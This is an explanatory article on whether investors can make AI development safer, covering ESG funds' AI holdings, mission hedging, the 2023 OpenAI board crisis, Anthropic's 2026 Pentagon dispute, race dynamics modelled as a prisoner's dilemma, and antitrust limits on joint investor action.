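An adviser can safely tell a client which companies a fund holds, what it excludes and how its manager voted, if the records support this. It is easy to check, for example, that a fund doesn't own Meta. To claim that a fund makes AI safer, an adviser would need evidence that the fund changed what developers do, which hardly any fund could supply. British advisers who made the claim without evidence would risk breaking the anti-greenwashing rule, which the regulator has begun to supervise actively, and American advisers could face fraud charges.

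The claim "invests in responsible AI companies" is vaguer and easier to make, so the adviser should ask who judged the companies responsible and by what standard. The highest grade any developer received in July's safety index was a C+.

Funds sold as ethical often own the AI companies a client is worried about. Vanguard's ESG U.S. Stock ETF excludes oil, tobacco, gambling and weapons, among others, but not AI. In 2025 its largest holdings included Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon. Excluding oil and weapons also gives technology companies a larger share of the fund, so someone who moved from an ordinary American index fund would probably have ended up with more AI. The iShares ESG Aware MSCI USA ETF, which stays close to the American market while favouring companies with better ESG ratings, also had Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet among its largest holdings. Neither fund promises safer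 AI, so neither is misleading about it, but a client could easily assume that "ESG" covers her concern.

New EU fund labels may not help much. In November 2026, EU negotiators agreed on three categories of fund: sustainable, transition and ESG basics, according to Sustainability Online's *EU reaches agreement on new sustainability disclosure rules for financial products* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, finansal ürünlerde sürdürülebilirlik kurallarını sadeleştirecek* reports that at least 70% of a fund's investments must fit its category's strategy, and that only funds in a category may make ESG claims in their names or marketing. The deal still needs formal approval and will apply two years after publication, so not before late 2028.

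A fund could have a fifth of its money in AI companies and still pass the 70% test, unless the rules on harmful industries exclude those companies. Eurosif (2026), which represents sustainable investors, complained in September that neither side in the negotiations had proposed criteria for funds with social aims. If the final text also lacks them, a fund could earn a label for its climate record without anyone examining its AI holdings.

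### Holding AI shares as a hedge

Some people who fear rapid progress in AI buy more AI shares. If AI advances fast, the shares should rise sharply and they can spend the gains on safety work. If it advances slowly, they lose some money but have less to worry about. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran studied this strategy for charitable endowments and called it mission hedging.

Suppose the doctor sets aside $10,000 to give away in five years. An index fund would turn it into $12,000 whatever happens. AI shares would turn it into $30,000 if AI advances fast, which has a 20% chance, and $7,500 if it doesn't. On average the shares also produce $12,000, so the choice depends on when a dollar does the most good:

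| A dollar's value to safety work if AI advances fast | Index fund | AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| Twice its value otherwise | 14,400 | 18,000 |
| The same | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Half its value otherwise | 10,800 | 9,000 |

(The results are in dollars, adjusted for how much good they do.)

The main objection is that a donated dollar may do less good when AI advances fast, because it arrives too late. Safety research takes years, and by the time the shares have tripled, developers may already have made the important decisions. Other donors would be richer too. The shares that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away were worth roughly $112 billion at the offering price. Even if only a small part of that went to safety, her extra $18,000 would add little. And if the fast advance ended in catastrophe, the shares might be worthless.

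A client might also have moral qualms about profiting from a technology she fears. Buying existing shares does little practical harm, but an adviser shouldn't try to argue her out of those qualms.

Hedging makes more sense for a translator who expects AI to take her job, because she would need the money herself, and soon after AI advanced. Her adviser should still keep the hedge small, since AI could take her work while competition between developers wiped out their profits. The doctor already has a modest hedge because a fifth of her index fund is in AI companies, and she would lose it if she excluded them.

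## When investor pressure fails or works against safety

Investors can make AI development safer only if they value care over speed, can recognise a careful developer, and have some way to influence a careless one. The careless developer must then change what it does, without a rival stepping in to do the same work less carefully.

Outsiders see little of developers' safety testing and founders control many of the votes, so it is doubtful that investors can tell which developers are safer or influence what they do. The other assumptions behind investor pressure can also be wrong.

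### Investors who profit from speed

A shareholder in a single developer gains a lot if its next model beats the competition, but bears only part of the loss if the model hurts somebody. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) calls an unregulated race for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". In *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*, Ortutay (2026) expected the listing to add to the pressure for profit at Anthropic, whose governance terms give it wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society.

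The best-known clash between a developer's investors and its board came at OpenAI in November 2023. A nonprofit board controlled the business, and investors had no say in who sat on it, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft got a few minutes' notice. The board also removed Greg Brockman as its chair, and he resigned the same day.

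The investors then did three things:

- Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pushed for Altman's return. When talks failed on Sunday night, he offered Altman and Brockman a new research lab at Microsoft, and Microsoft promised jobs to any OpenAI staff who followed.
- Venture investors, including Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures, also pressed for his return, and some investors looked into suing the board.
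- Thrive had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, so many employees stood to lose money as well as a boss they liked.

By Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted Altman out, signed it too. Altman was back four days after his dismissal, following a staff revolt and what Stokel-Walker calls "huge pressure from investors". Three of the four directors left the board.

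The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board and found in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust had led to it, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety may have been part of the reason trust broke down. But no dangerous model was waiting for release, and the board had not tried to stop one, so the evidence doesn't support the view that investors overrode a board that wanted to slow down.

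The case does show that investors with no vote can help reverse a board's decision within days. Microsoft's job offers mattered most, because they made the staff's threat to leave believable. Investors wanted to protect the company's value, and they would probably have the same reason to resist if a board dismissed a chief executive over safety.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

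In 2026 Anthropic's investors had to decide whether to back the company as it lost business by keeping its limits on how customers could use its models. The US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate the company a "supply-chain risk", which could force military suppliers to stop using it too.

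The contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026). The designation was a much bigger threat because sales to businesses made up about 80% of revenue, and investors had recently put in $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

Most of the big investors publicly stayed out of the argument. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth and declined to take Anthropic's side. The investors' silence is hard to interpret, because one told Albergotti that speaking up might inflame the dispute, and another said Anthropic had asked them to say nothing.

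Investors were more active in private. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) describes talks between Anthropic's executives and the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq, and investors calling their contacts in the administration. The investors wanted a settlement that would avoid the designation. Some were frustrated with Dario Amodei for antagonising officials, and one person called the dispute "an ego and diplomacy problem". But some investors also thought that Amodei could no longer give in without alienating employees and the customers who had come to Anthropic for its stance.

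The six investors Mathews interviewed disagreed about the company's position. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap opposed it. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the company to gain more than it lost, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't. Six of roughly 270 investors are too few to show what most wanted, and the largest investors have more influence than the rest.

Anthropic kept its limits although investors wanted a compromise, and hardly any of the largest investors defended those limits in public. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, according to Nolan. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

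Amazon later intervened more directly. According to Masnick of the technology site Techdirt, in June it alerted the government to a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, shortly before the order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 model offline. The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown* also traces the warning to Amazon. A large investor helped to stop a model within days, without voting or selling shares. But Amazon also builds competing models and depends on the government's goodwill, so it may have had reasons other than safety.

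### Rivals who do the work instead

On the Friday that Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to take its place at the Pentagon. Altman said the deal contained similar prohibitions, so the switch may not have removed the limits. A competitor could likewise replace a company that slows down for safety.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models, so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps:

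1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Altman and Elon Musk both supported the call, as Kræmer and Rønning (2026) report in *KI-toppsjefar fryktar utviklinga*, but supporting a joint slowdown doesn't commit anyone to going first. In a June report, Anthropic had offered to pause only if its competitors verifiably paused too, according to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, and the prospectus took much the same position in October. Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down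 themselves* (2026) states the libertarian objection in its title.

The table shows why a company might refuse to be the first to slow down development. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down. The figures are hypothetical profits in billions of dollars.

| | B slows down | B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A earns 60, B earns 60 | A earns 20, B earns 80 |
| **A keeps going** | A earns 80, B earns 20 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

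If B slows down, A earns 80 by keeping going and 60 by slowing down. If B keeps going, A earns 40 by keeping going and 20 by slowing down. A therefore does better to keep going whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both keep going and earn 40 each, although they would have earned 60 each if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

### Could an investor who owns both change the result?

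A pension fund that owns 1% of A and 1% of B doesn't care which wins. It earns $1.2 billion if both slow down, $1 billion if only one does, and $0.8 billion if neither does. It should therefore want both to slow down, even if it ignores any harm to its other holdings.

This depends heavily on the assumption that racing wastes money, for instance because both companies buy more chips and cut their prices. Suppose instead that customers pay so much for faster progress that each company earns $70 billion when both race. The fund then makes $1.4 billion from a race and $1.2 billion from a joint slowdown. It would want a slowdown only if the race cost the other companies in which it owns 1% more than an extra $20 billion in total, which is the universal owner argument again.

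Competition from other developers could also remove the financial incentive to slow down. If a third company that the fund doesn't own kept going and took $25 billion of profit from each of the two that slowed down, those two would earn $35 billion each, less than the $40 billion they each get from racing. Even without a third company, the fund would have to persuade two sets of managers, each of whom wants to win.

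Its best chance is to change what each company expects of the other. In the first table, when B is racing, A gains by slowing first if it thinks B is more likely than not to follow. At a 60% chance, A can expect 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = $44 billion, compared with $40 billion if the race continues. B is more likely to follow if it can verify that A has slowed, and Amodei's outside evaluators could supply that evidence. An investor who owns shares in both companies might therefore achieve more by asking each for evaluators than by asking either for a delay.

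On 30 November, five weeks after publishing its prospectus, Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own. It postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Gangwar (2026), *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). It also introduced a 14-day wait before its most advanced models can help to improve later ones (Reuters (2026), *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). The law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, much longer than the one Anthropic has adopted alone.

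Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that they were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading, a rise that added roughly $130 billion to the company's value. One morning's trading in a volatile share can't show that investors reward caution. They may have thought a law had become more likely and would hold back Anthropic's rivals, or simply have liked that the company was able to wait. But the rise counts against the view that shareholders always demand speed.

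### Antitrust limits on joint action

Investors who want several developers to slow down would have more influence together, but American antitrust law restricts agreements that reduce competition. The most relevant case is about coal. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index managers, in a federal court in Texas. The states' theory runs as follows:

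1. The three managers owned large stakes in the same competing coal companies.
2. They joined climate groups and made public commitments to push companies towards lower emissions.
3. They used their votes and their meetings with managers to get the companies to produce less coal.
4. Coal prices rose, so households paid more for electricity while the coal companies' shareholders, including the managers' funds, made more money.

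The states rely mainly on the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the Clayton Act, which bans buying shares when doing so may substantially lessen competition. The Clayton Act exempts investors who hold shares solely as an investment and don't use them to reduce competition. The managers deny the claims. BlackRock argued that it makes no sense to accuse it of investing in companies in order to harm them.

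The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission backed the states' reading of the law in May 2025. That August, Judge Jeremy Kernodle dismissed a few claims under state law and let the rest go ahead. A judge assumes the allegations are true at that stage, so the ruling didn't establish that the managers had conspired. It still showed that index managers can face years of litigation over what they regard as ordinary stewardship.

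Two cases against oil companies suggest which antitrust arguments work. A federal judge in New Mexico let the core of a lawsuit proceed against shale producers accused of conspiring to slow production and raise prices (Law360, *Hess, Pioneer, Others Can't Duck Shale Oil Price-Fix Claims*). Michigan alleged that oil companies had colluded to delay the move to cleaner energy, but a court dismissed the case because it wasn't convinced that the alleged conspiracy had directly caused customers to overpay (Drugmand, 2026, *Court Nixes Michigan’s Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil*). An agreement to delay AI models would be more like the shale case if customers could show that it had kept prices up.

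In the payoff table, the developers' combined profit rises from $80 billion to $120 billion when both slow down. That outcome is good for safety, but it is also what a cartel would want, and a safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

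The risk depends on what investors ask for and how they ask:

| Request | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One fund asks one developer to admit outside evaluators | Low |
| Many funds publish the same request for evaluators, and each votes as it chooses | Fairly low |
| A fund tells one developer when a rival plans to release a model | High |
| Funds that own competing developers agree to press them all to delay | High |

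The coalition of 64 investors described earlier asks companies for principles and human rights assessments, which is much safer than asking for a common release date.

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could grant developers an antitrust exemption, but Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because an exemption that let rivals agree on a slower pace could also let them keep prices high. A narrow exemption that required a regulator to be present at their discussions would be easier to defend.

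Politics may deter managers as much as the law does. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes how BlackRock has regained the support of the state's Republican leaders while investing heavily in data centres and the gas plants that power them. A manager with that much invested in AI infrastructure has less reason to ask developers to slow down, even if antitrust law allows it.

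### Developers who don't need the money

Investors' influence over some developers has already peaked. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its listing and still had $131 billion left. With the proceeds of the offering, it has about $210 billion, roughly a quarter of what it has committed to spend on computing. Anthropic will need revenue or new money to pay for the rest, but an investor's threat to withhold new money would put little pressure on it today.

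Alphabet and Meta can pay for much of their AI work from advertising, and their founders can outvote all other shareholders. OpenAI is more exposed to investor pressure because it still needs to raise money. Investors who want to attach safety conditions probably have their best chance with OpenAI, before it goes public.

Even a developer short of cash can look for funders with other priorities. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, has invested in both OpenAI and xAI. In a 2025 memo obtained by WIRED, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although he was unhappy about enriching authoritarian rulers. A government may fund AI for military or political advantage and accept a lower return, so a boycott by pension funds would matter even less to the developers it supports. But states can also be demanding investors. Norway's oil fund,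 for example, has published stricter expectations on AI than most private managers have.

### Safety as a selling point

The best commercial counterargument is that customers want safe products. A company that uses Claude to handle its accounts has good reason to pay more for a model that doesn't leak data or ignore instructions. If businesses still provide 80% of Anthropic's revenue, a 1% rise in their spending would bring in about $540 million a year at the third-quarter rate. Even if only half of that were profit, it would cover the $200 million test environment, which didn't pay for itself in the earlier valuation.

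Amodei relies on this reply in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls it a "Race to the Top", in which a developer shows that a careful practice is possible and others copy it to compete for talent and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in that practice. The Pentagon dispute offers some support, since Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores and Anthropic had a record day for sign-ups.

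Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy also pushes rivals to race on capability. He thinks the strategy's benefits don't justify this, because he finds Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate and because a company can set a good example without being in the lead. He also suspects that some recruits name a safety practice because they think it will help them get the job. Another weakness is that customers pay to protect themselves. A bank will pay for a model that keeps its records private, but it has no more reason than a shareholder to pay for protecting strangers from a biological weapon. Caution can also drive customers away, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the Pentagon dispute could lead some to delay or cancel purchases.

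### Law, liability and staff

Investors are one of several groups that can put pressure on a developer, and they are rarely the strongest.

| Pressure | Does it reach rivals? | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Yes, if they own them, but joint requests are risky | Months or years | Founders' votes, and profits from speed |
| Law | Yes, within the country or state | Years to pass, sometimes days to enforce | Politics, and developers abroad |
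| Liability | Yes, where victims can sue | Years, and usually after the harm | A developer can't pay more than it has |
| Staff | Only if rivals' staff act too | Days | They may own shares, or may leave for a rival |

Of the four, only law can change everyone's payoffs at once. If a regulator imposed a $30 billion fine on any developer that kept going, a company that raced alone would earn $50 billion instead of $80 billion. Two racing companies would earn $10 billion each, while one that slowed alone would still earn $20 billion. Each company would therefore earn more by slowing down, whatever the other did. Tore Wig, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, told Kræmer and Rønning that companies in such an intense race can't be expected to regulate themselves. But legislators must pass any such law, and Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that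 Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

Stronger liability would also give investors more reason to ask about safety, because it threatens the profits they care about. Amodei wants regulation in addition to existing liability, and wants companies held responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

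Staff can act fastest. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in 2025. One person leaving has much less effect. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity by 2030, and the company carried on. The most powerful staff revolt in the industry's history, at OpenAI in 2023, brought back the chief executive, but the staff were not asking for more caution.

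American antitrust law generally protects joint efforts to persuade the government, even when the resulting law would reduce competition. Investors who can't agree to press developers for a slower pace without antitrust risk can therefore jointly ask Congress for a rule that binds all developers. They can also ask each developer to disclose what it lobbies for, which would make it harder for a company to call for regulation in public and oppose it in private.
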